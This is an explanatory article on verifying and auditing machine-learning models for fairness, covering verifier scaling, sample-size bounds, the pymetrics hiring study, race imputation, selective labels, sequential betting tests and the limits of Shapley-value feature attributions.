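The two quarters below zero mirror those above it, so four pieces complete the proof. This method, called branch and bound, needs much more computation as features are added, because cutting each of ten features into four makes more than a million pieces. Verifiers often split on whether a neuron is on or off instead, but the number of on-off patterns also grows exponentially.

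In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the proof into cases based on the difference between a neuron's values in the two copies of the network. They wanted to prove that similar inputs get similar outputs, which resembles individual fairness for scores, although their networks handled aircraft collision avoidance and images. Their method solved more problems than splitting on single neurons did in four of their five problem sets.

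### What a proof adds to a test

If a tester switches the recorded sex of 10,000 randomly chosen applicants and no decision changes, the tester can be 95% confident that sex would change the decision for fewer than about 3 applicants in 10,000. Among a million applicants, that could still be about 300 people. A proof over all inputs rules out any such case, including for people unlike anyone in the test data. It also stays valid when the applicant pool changes, because it doesn't depend on who applies.

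But "all inputs" includes people who can't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years' experience. Such a counterexample disproves the claim even though no real person is affected. The inspector can exclude impossible combinations beforehand, but finding a realistic pair still doesn't show how common such pairs are. Fairify's 19 failures are therefore weak evidence of how many people those classifiers would treat differently.

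In *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022) measure how unfair a network is by computing the whole region of inputs it accepts for each value of the protected attribute, then finding where the regions differ. Suppose a rule requires five years' experience from men and six from women, and experience runs from 0 to 20 years. The regions differ over one year in twenty, or 5% of the range. But if 15% of applicants have between five and six years' experience, the decision depends on sex for 15% of applicants. Calculating the 5% requires no data about people, but calculating the 15% requires a population model.

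The method needs the network's weights because it traces sets of inputs through the layers, although the paper describes it as needing only black-box access. It also works only with few features. With 11 continuous features, each divided into ten intervals, the calculation has 100 billion cells.

A test that changes only the protected attribute is also easy to pass, because a model that ignores sex always passes it. Such a model, like the rule about unbroken employment, may still select men and women at different rates. A model can also meet a group criterion but fail this test. Albarghouthi and colleagues made one tree satisfy their group criterion with all three population models by reversing 15% of its unfavourable decisions about women. Accuracy fell only from 79% to 76%, but the tree now treated men and women who were otherwise identical differently.

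### How large a network verifiers can handle

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) gives recent figures for fairness proofs on two networks trained on census income data, one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and the other with a single hidden layer of 50. For each person in a sample, the tool tries to prove that the prediction stays the same when the protected attribute changes. A stricter version also lets the other features vary by a set amount.

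| Variation allowed in other features | People certified, 24 neurons | People certified, 50 neurons | Average time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 89% | 87% | under 1 second for both |
| 0.05 | 69% | 71% | 2 and 22 seconds |
| 0.10 | 22% | 27% | 6 and 99 seconds |

Some of this decline would remain even with a perfect verifier. Anyone close to the model's decision boundary has near neighbours on the other side, so no tool could certify them once other features are allowed to vary. Each certificate also covers only one person, which is much weaker than a proof for everyone who might apply.

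Verifiers can handle larger networks when checking properties other than fairness. Fukuda and colleagues worked with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons. Their method and the faster one it builds on together solved 319 of 817 problems, with time limits between seven minutes and two hours. For the image networks, each proof covered only images close to one particular picture.

Methods for proving group fairness have also advanced since FairSquare. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 method by Boetius and colleagues that bounds a neural network's selection rates by repeatedly splitting the range of inputs. Tumlin and colleagues list group fairness as future work for their tool, which also cannot yet handle the attention layers that today's language models depend on.

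In 2019, VeriFair checked a model with 16 million parameters, far more than any of these proofs can handle. Sampling time depends on how long the model takes to run, not on its internal structure. Someone inspecting a large model can therefore estimate its selection rates very precisely for a stated population, but probably can't prove that it never treats two similar people differently.

### Making the network provable

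Because trained networks are hard to verify, some researchers build a fairness guarantee into the training. Zhang and Sun start with a network that is easy to prove fair, such as one that gives everyone the same output. They then train it with updates designed to preserve that property, using randomised response, which protects sensitive answers by randomly altering some of them. The finished network needs no separate fairness proof, but a firm could get the same guarantee by deleting the protected attribute.

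Ma and colleagues repair existing networks instead. They choose a set of people whom the network treats unfairly and calculate bounds that cover everyone similar to each of them. A solver then adjusts the last layer so that, within each set of similar people, everyone gets the same decision. Earlier methods adjusted the network using sampled pairs and could miss the people in between. The guarantee covers only the chosen people and those similar to them. In tests on the full datasets, the repair removed about 96% of the unfairness on average, compared with 71% for the best earlier method.

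## Testing a deployed system from its decisions

Most people who want to check a deployed system cannot inspect the model. A regulator may have a file of past decisions, and a researcher may have black-box access. Either is enough to estimate how often each group gets a favourable decision.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much it helps to see inside a model as well as query it. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data, then trained other networks to estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups, using 4 to 100 queries. With all but the smallest estimating networks, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. They suggest this is because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the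 outputs already contain the necessary information. Their classifiers had only five input features, but that reasoning applies to models of any size.

### How many decisions are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works for any model. Suppose an auditor draws n people at random from a group with true selection rate p and observes a rate of p̂. Then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²).

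To estimate the gap between two groups to within 0.05, it is enough to estimate each group's rate to within 0.025. For 95% confidence in the gap, each of the two estimates can have a 2.5% chance of missing. Setting 2 × exp(−2n × 0.025²) equal to 0.025 gives

n = ln(80) ÷ 0.00125 ≈ 3,506 people from each group.

This figure is cautious. Applying the inequality once, directly to the difference between the rates, lowers it to 1,476, and the usual approximation, which gave the margins of error for the shortlist, lowers it to at most about 770. But the original, larger sample also gives each group's own rate to within 2.5 points.

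Halving the tolerance quadruples the required sample size. This requirement applies to each group separately, and *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) also counts sample size per group. If group b makes up 2% of applicants, the auditor needs records for about 175,000 applicants to find 3,506 of its members. If the file contains only 100 members of group b, the same calculation gives their selection rate to within about 15 percentage points, regardless of the size of group a.

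Some groups are so small that even extreme results are not significant evidence of bias. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a group's results must be, given its size, to count as significant. For example, a system that selects 20% of people overall would reject every member of a group of 13 by chance 5.5% of the time, so even rejecting the whole group would not be significant at the 5% level.

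Checking many positions at once takes even more data. If an auditor wants 95% confidence in the gaps for 100 positions together, each gap can have only a 0.05% chance of error, which raises the sample to 7,190 people per group, about twice as many as for one position. Each position also needs its own applicants, so the total grows from about 7,000 people to more than 1.4 million.

An audit's verdict can also change with the system's numerical settings when the measured gap is close to the threshold. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran the same models under different settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic, and compared the fairness gaps with a tolerance of 0.05 each time. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the 95% interval from sampling contained 0.05, and in none of the 43 where it didn't. Auditors should be able to report "undecided" as well as pass and fail.

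### Which decisions to count together

Two positions can each fail the four-fifths rule while the firm as a whole passes.

| | Selected from group a | Selected from group b | Impact ratio of group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position one | 450 of 900 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Position two | 90 of 100 (90%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 570 of 1,000 (57%) | 1.00 |

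Group b does much worse for each position but slightly better overall, because most of its members applied for position two, which was easier to get. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Rates can also be equal for every position but differ overall.

Someone who applies for position one competes only with the other applicants for it, so it makes sense to test each position separately. The combined figures matter more if the firm decides which position to consider each person for, because it could then steer one group towards the worse jobs.

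### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that combined figures concealed disparities in real hiring decisions. The study used records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions. The 156 employers come from 11 industries, including finance, manufacturing and warehousing, and just over half have annual revenues above $5 billion.

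Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in pymetrics' database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, 58.2% of the applicants for a position were recommended. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejected, because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average and employers were unlikely to look at them all.

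Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, above the 80% that the four-fifths rule requires. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

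Even if there were no real differences, about 39 of the 772 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. To allow for this, Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the m results from the smallest p-value to the largest. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The correction finds the last result whose p-value is at most 0.05 × rank ÷ m, and keeps that result and all those ranked before it. It is meant to ensure that, on average, no more than 5% of the results kept are false alarms.

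| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Positions with adverse impact, corrected | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Group's applications that went to the corrected set | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
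| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Black applicants sent a quarter of their applications to about a tenth of the positions tested, so these positions received more applications than average. This is partly a result of the method, since a given gap is more likely to be significant when more people apply. The correction also does not account for how the comparison group is chosen. Each group is compared with whichever group did best in the same data, and chance tends to make the best result look better than it is, especially where few people applied. However, Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected counts may be just as relevant to an agency choosing which employers to investigate.

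Combining positions by occupation type hid the disparities in every type except architecture and engineering. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors test each position separately, but the official example for New York City's audit law appears to combine positions and even employers.

The records also made it possible to follow people from one employer to another. Among those who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. One reason for the gap is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the decisions were independent.

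Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the positions and applications affected. That is reasonable for the totals, but the missing data could have raised or lowered the impact ratio of a particular position. They also studied only one vendor, and its games may not resemble software that reads CVs. They had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not compare error rates. They also could not see how employers used the recommendations, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers as well. In the United States, adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't establish that an employer broke the law.

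### When nobody recorded race

Many auditors have no data on race. US law generally bars lenders from collecting it for loans other than mortgages. Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 in December 2026 to stop collecting employers' figures on the race and sex of their workers. The commission had used these figures for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, although they covered staff rather than applicants and so did not give selection rates.

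Auditors without such data often guess race from names and addresses. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, calculates the probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ [the sum of the same product over all groups].

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.02% of all Black Americans and 0.005% of all white Americans. Someone with that surname who lives there is Black with probability 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005), or 80%. The formula assumes that within each racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

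In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a version of the method that also uses first names. Their data covered 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race, and they assigned each voter the race with the highest estimated probability. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white, and 35% of Black voters were not labelled Black. The researchers then assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area, and compared the gaps in premiums.

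| Average premium compared with white voters | Self-reported race | Guessed race, mixing of groups only | Guessed race, full result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | $2.66 higher | $1.71 higher | $3.42 higher |
| Asian voters | $2.04 higher | $1.68 higher | $1.77 higher |

Wrong guesses mix white voters into the other groups, which pulls every group's average towards the white average. This effect alone would have reduced the Black–white gap to $1.71. But the errors also depend on where people live, and so do premiums. The method is more likely to label a Black voter white in a mostly white area, so the people it labels Black come disproportionately from mostly Black areas. For Black voters, this second effect outweighed the first and exaggerated the gap. Real insurers also consider driving records and other factors, so location may matter less in their data than it did here.

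*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found that the result also depends on how sure the auditor has to be before assigning someone to a group. Errors also arise when women take the surname of a husband of another race, according to *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026), which predicts that the problem will persist even with a leading method for correcting such estimates.

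Guessing race more accurately would not solve the problem completely. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that proxies generally can't determine the size of a disparity, and calculates the range of possible values instead. Suppose 1,000 applicants share a surname and a neighbourhood, half are Black and half are white, and a lender approves 500. The lender may have approved every white applicant and no Black ones, or the reverse, and the names and addresses couldn't show which. Xin and colleagues mention another approach, in which a trusted third party holds people's self-reported race and makes the comparison without showing the insurer anyone's race.

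### Outcomes of the people turned away

An auditor can check demographic parity without knowing how anyone's case turned out. Error rates are harder to check because outcomes are usually known only for the people accepted, a problem called selective labels. A lender, for example, usually can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
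| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 | 400 |
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 360 |
| Rejected, but would have repaid | 0 to 400 | 0 to 600 |
| True positive rate | 57% to 100% | 38% to 100% |

The approval rates are 60% and 40%, so the lender fails demographic parity. It satisfies predictive parity, which concerns only approved applicants, because 90% of them repaid in each group. But the records don't show whether creditworthy applicants in the two groups had an equal chance of a loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a measure based only on accepted people misses any disparity among those rejected.

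Lenders often fill the gap with "reject inference", which estimates the missing outcomes from those of accepted applicants, as *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes. If we assume that 90% of the rejected applicants would have repaid too, the true positive rates are 60% and 40%, the same as the approval rates. If instead 34% of those rejected in group a and 15% in group b would have repaid, the true positive rate is 80% in both groups. The lender can't tell from past records which assumption is right. It could find out by approving a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally reject, at the cost of some bad loans, but a court could hardly release defendants at random for the same purpose.

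Even when everyone's true outcome is known, testing equal opportunity takes more data than testing demographic parity, because it uses only people whose true outcome is positive. If a fifth of a group is qualified, finding 3,506 qualified members means examining about 17,500 people. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) also found equal opportunity harder to test in its experiments, because fewer people were available for the comparison.

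### Monitoring a system in use

A single audit covers one model and one group of applicants. Firms retrain their models and change where they advertise, so auditors may need to keep checking, which computer scientists call runtime monitoring. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes how to check the decisions a deployed system makes, rather than everything it might do. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets users write fairness criteria as formulas containing conditional probabilities and monitors them as decisions arrive.

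Repeating an ordinary test many times makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor tests new data every month at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals also fail under continuous monitoring. VeriFair needed a wider margin for the same reason.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this problem with imaginary bets against the claim that a system is fair:

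1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Choose a stake λ before seeing the next decision about one person from each group.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(D_a − D_b), where each D is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 for an unfavourable one.
4. Conclude that the system is unfair if the wealth ever reaches 20. Otherwise return to step 2.

With a stake of 0.4, the wealth rises by 40% when the system selects only the person from group a, and falls by 40% when it selects only the person from group b. Otherwise it stays the same. If both groups have the same selection rate, a rise and a fall are equally likely, so no choice of stakes makes a profit on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. A threshold of 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, even if the auditor checks the wealth after every decision and continues indefinitely.

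Smaller gaps take longer to detect. If the selection rates are 50% and 30%, the best stake is 0.4, and the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 73 pairs of people. If the rates are 50% and 48%, the best stake is 0.04, and it takes about 7,500 pairs. An auditor doesn't know the rates beforehand, so the method learns the stake from earlier results, which takes somewhat longer. To allow a gap of five percentage points, the auditor makes two series of bets, one for each direction, and subtracts 0.05 from the difference in decisions in each. The auditor reports a violation if the wealth from either series reaches 40.

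Chugg and colleagues compared betting with ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test without correction sometimes gave a false alarm rate above 50%. Making the test twice as strict with each new batch of data reduced false alarms, but the test usually took longer than betting to detect a real gap. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. Betting detected the change and kept its false alarms within the limit, which the stricter ordinary test did not always do.

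The auditor can also use records gathered for another purpose, if the auditor knows how likely each person was to be included. For instance, if people from one region were twice as likely to be included as everyone else, each of them counts half as much. Monitoring many positions at the same time again requires a correction. With 100 positions, the auditor could raise the threshold for each from 20 to 2,000. According to *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026), earlier work on auditing many streams of decisions relied on this simple approach.

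A betting test can miss a gap that opens briefly and then closes, because its guarantee of detection applies only to gaps that last. Wealth below 20 isn't evidence of fairness either, since there may have been too few decisions to detect a gap. To show that a gap is within a tolerance, the auditor needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remains valid however often the auditor checks them. Monitoring error rates takes even longer, because a loan may take years to default, and by then the lender may have replaced the model that approved it.

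### Limits of black-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can test unusual cases without waiting for real applicants. But a model with 40 yes-or-no features has about a trillion possible inputs, so a million different queries would cover only about one in a million of them. The auditor can still estimate rates from a random sample, provided that the model and the population stay the same. A finite black-box audit establishes a system's decisions only for the cases examined, so a pass doesn't ensure that the system used later is the one audited. That would require a further measure, such as a cryptographic commitment to the model.

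## Explanations that score each input

A rejected applicant may care more about why the model rejected them than about selection rates. The usual formal answer is an attribution, which gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call attribution one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and the people who use them.

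Suppose the shortlisting firm records two yes-or-no features. Feature 1 is 1 if the applicant has five years of unbroken employment. Feature 2 is 1 if the applicant holds a professional licence, which the licensing body grants after five years of unbroken work and cancels if the holder takes a break. In the firm's data the two features are always equal. An "employment model" uses only feature 1 and shortlists everyone for whom it is 1. A "licence model" does the same with feature 2. The two models make the same decision about every applicant, but the best-known attribution methods explain those decisions in opposite ways.

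### Sharing out the credit

Most of these methods borrow from Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist who proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members in 1953. His method starts from a value function v, which gives the amount v(S) that each set S of members could win without the others. For a machine learning model, the members are features, and v(S) is the output when the model has only the features in S. The popular software package SHAP estimates the resulting scores.

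To find a feature's Shapley value, add the features one at a time, note how much v changes when this one joins, and average over every possible order. As a formula, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = the sum, over every set S without i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of features and |S| the number in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features this becomes

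φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})],

and likewise for φ₂.

We compare an applicant who has both features, written (1,1), with a baseline applicant who has neither, (0,0). Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others take the baseline's. For the employment model, v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 0 and v({1,2}) = 1. So φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0. The attributions are (1,0) for the employment model and, by the same calculation, (0,1) for the licence model.

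### What the axioms settle

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all features) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

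The proof is short for two features. Let a be what feature 1 adds on its own, b what feature 2 adds on its own, and c the rest of the total. Then v is the sum of three value functions, one for each amount. Feature 1 must get all of a, because feature 2 is a null player in that function, and feature 2 must get all of b for the same reason. Neither feature produces any of c without the other, so by symmetry they share it equally. By additivity, φ₁ = a + c/2 and φ₂ = b + c/2. A third model that demanded both unbroken employment and a licence would also make the same decisions about every real applicant. For that model, a and b would be 0 and c would be 1, so the scores would be (½,½).

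The proof takes the value function v as given. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, stress that the Shapley values are unique only once someone has chosen v. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, point out that no formal proof connects Shapley values to any specific property that an explanation should have. The proof of uniqueness therefore shows that these rules allow only one way to divide the credit, but not that the result answers an applicant's question.

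Choosing another method may not change the scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that when a model reads only one feature, any method that satisfies efficiency and gives zero to features that never affect the output must give that feature all the credit. In the employment model, the scores must add up to 1 and the licence must get 0, so the only possible scores are (1,0). The result also applies to Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the applicant.

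Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider such axioms too restrictive and keep only a version of additivity. In one method they derive, a feature's score is the average output when that feature is fixed and the other takes every value from 0 to 1. For the applicant at (1,1), the employment model would then give unbroken employment a score of 1 and the licence a score of ½, even though the model ignores the licence. This seems a serious drawback of the more flexible axioms.

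### Filling in absent features

A model built for two features can't run on one, so every value function needs a rule for replacing missing features. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several, including a fixed baseline and random draws from the data. Suppose 40% of applicants are at (1,1) and 60% are at (0,0). The applicant at (1,1) then gets the following scores.

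| Replacement for absent features | Employment model | Licence model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with neither feature | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Baseline with both features | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Marginal: values from a random applicant | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.6) |
| Conditional: values from a random applicant who shares the known features | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3) |

If the baseline has both features, there is no difference in output to explain. The marginal rule starts from the average output of 0.4, which leaves 0.6 to divide between the features. The conditional rule takes into account that every applicant with a licence also has unbroken employment, so in the employment model v({2}) is 1 instead of 0.4. The licence then gets a score of ½(1 − 0.4) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.3, although the model doesn't use it.

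Both rules have drawbacks. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the conditional rule requires a further model of how the features are related, while the marginal rule (which it calls interventional) runs the model on unfamiliar inputs. Here, the marginal rule runs the employment model on an applicant with unbroken employment but no licence, and no such person exists. But the two models differ only on such applicants, so a method that avoids them can't tell the models apart.

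*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) defends both rules as answers to different questions. Marginal scores reflect which inputs the model uses, and conditional scores also reflect how the inputs are correlated. On this view, (0.6, 0) and (0.3, 0.3) are both correct.

An attribution is an exact but narrow measure of how far a feature moves a particular model's output, averaged over every order of adding the features and using a stated rule for absent ones. A reader can't interpret the score without knowing that rule. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist of what to report with the scores.

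Once the baseline is fixed, anyone with black-box access can check the scores by running the model on every combination of present and absent features. Two features require four runs, but thirty require more than a billion, so in practice software estimates the scores from a sample of these combinations.

### Would changing a feature change the output?

Users often want to know something else, such as whether another year's experience would help. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied how well attributions answer such questions. Their theorem covers methods that are linear and complete (their word for efficient). Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would give it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

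Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading a feature's attribution alone is guaranteed to do better than guessing at whether the output rises or falls when the feature increases slightly. A user who recognises each rising model at least 80% of the time will also call some falling model rising at least 80% of the time. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours near the applicant's value, such as responding to the feature and ignoring it.

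The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously and that the baseline includes values outside the small range in question. It also assumes that the model could behave one way inside this range and quite differently outside it, as ordinary neural networks can. It doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, because the attributions then reveal the direction.

The theorem can be illustrated with models whose only feature is years of unbroken employment, instead of the yes-or-no employment feature. One model's score rises steadily from 0.2 at zero years to 0.7 at five years, and keeps rising. Another model's score also starts at 0.2, but it peaks at 0.8 at four years, falls to 0.7 at five, and keeps falling. For an applicant with five years of employment and a baseline of zero years, efficiency fixes the attribution at 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 in both models. A sixth year would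 raise the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second. The attribution can't show this difference because it depends on how far the score is from the baseline score, not on the slope at five years.

A worst-case theorem does not show how well attribution methods work on the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions revealed that the output was sensitive to a feature and in which direction the feature affected it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on images.

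They recommend stating the question precisely and running the model to answer it. Running the model with six years shows whether a sixth year would help. For the two yes-or-no features, one query about an imaginary applicant with a licence but no unbroken employment can distinguish the employment model from the licence model. Far more queries are needed when many features may change together. In one of their examples, it takes about 20,000 queries to have a 90% chance of detecting a model's sensitivity to small changes in ten features, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

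### High scores for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva compare Shapley values with a logical notion of relevance. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of features whose values fix the output whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it without losing this guarantee. A feature is relevant to the decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise.

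Létoffé and colleagues give a small example, which we can restate with the same two features. A model gives 1 point to everyone with unbroken employment. Applicants without it get 1.5 points if they hold a licence and −0.5 if they don't. An applicant with both gets 1 point, which unbroken employment guarantees on its own, so the licence is irrelevant. If all four combinations count equally when filling in absent features, then v(∅) = 0.75, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1.25 and v({1,2}) = 1. The scores are

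φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

φ₂ = ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25.

The feature that settles the output gets zero, and all the credit goes to the one that makes no difference to this applicant.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, for any number of yes-or-no features from four upwards, some models give an irrelevant feature the largest score for some inputs. They assume that every combination of absent features is equally likely. Their results show less about how common the problem is. With four features, their lower bound guarantees that about 250 of the 65,536 possible yes-or-no models give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score for some input. The true number may be much higher, but the guaranteed share shrinks towards zero as features are added.

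The scores in the example satisfy all four axioms. The licence gets credit because it raises the average output over applicants who might lack unbroken employment, but that doesn't show whether it affects this applicant. Calling the example a "refutation" of the mathematics is therefore too strong, though the example does refute the common reading of a zero as "this feature didn't matter".

Some of the critics blame the value function. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé and colleagues argue that Shapley values themselves are sound, and they set v(S) to 1 if the features in S are enough to determine the output and 0 otherwise. This gives the scores (1,0) in the example, and in general it gives zero only to irrelevant features, and to all of them. On 11 datasets, they compared the top five features under the new scores with SHAP's, using a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical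 rankings. Average agreement ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on measurements of iris flowers. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", though this describes the digit result much better than the iris result.

The new scores don't help with duplicated features. Unbroken employment alone determines the employment model's output, and the licence alone determines the licence model's, so the two models' scores are again (1,0) and (0,1).

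### Rankings that change when the firm retrains

The employment model and the licence model could come from the same training program run twice. Training usually involves some random choices, and if two features carry the same information, chance may decide which one the model relies on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask what this means for a ranking of features by importance. They define three properties:

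- A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (Bilodeau and colleagues use "complete" for something else.)

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking has all three when features are collinear, meaning correlated with one another. The proof assumes what they call the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a collinear group, training can produce one model in which the first scores higher and another in which the second does.

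Suppose a ranking had all three properties. Because it is complete, it puts either unbroken employment or the licence on top. If it puts unbroken employment on top, then because it is stable, it does so for the licence model too. But that model's attributions are (0,1), so the ranking isn't faithful to it. If the ranking puts the licence on top, the employment model gives the same contradiction.

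The proof checker Lean has confirmed this argument with the Rashomon property as the only assumption. The theorem follows almost immediately from that assumption, so its practical importance depends on how often trained models disagree.

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They used XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, and ranked features by the average size of their SHAP scores. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in the less common order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 features.

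A single unstable pair among thousands is enough to count toward the 68%, so the figure doesn't mean that 68% of rankings are worthless. Caraker and colleagues call it conservative because a test with 20 models can easily miss an unstable pair. But testing many pairs makes false alarms more likely. If a pair's less common order has a true frequency of 5%, it will still exceed the 10% mark in about 8% of 20-model tests.

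Correlation alone doesn't cause instability. In data on 32,581 loans from the company Lending Club, three pairs of features were correlated but none was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. When importance is similar, instability can affect the main reasons that lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of rejected applicants would have received a different main reason from at least one of 25 equally legitimate models.

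Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions over many models and reporting a tie when the data can't separate two features. The average of (1,0) and (0,1) is (½,½), so unbroken employment and the licence would share first place. This gives up completeness to gain stability. To put two features in the right order with 95% probability takes about

2.7 × (σ ÷ Δ)² models,

where Δ is the difference between their average scores and σ is how much that difference typically varies from model to model. If Δ is only 0.15 times σ, the firm needs about 120 models.

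The average score of ½ for the licence describes what the training process tends to produce, not the one model the firm uses. If the firm uses the employment model, telling an applicant that the licence mattered is false. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP is correct for each single model, and present their average as an explanation of the whole family of models. A firm could instead report one score for the licence and employment together. By efficiency, their two scores add up to 1 in both models, so the joint score is faithful to each and doesn't change with retraining.

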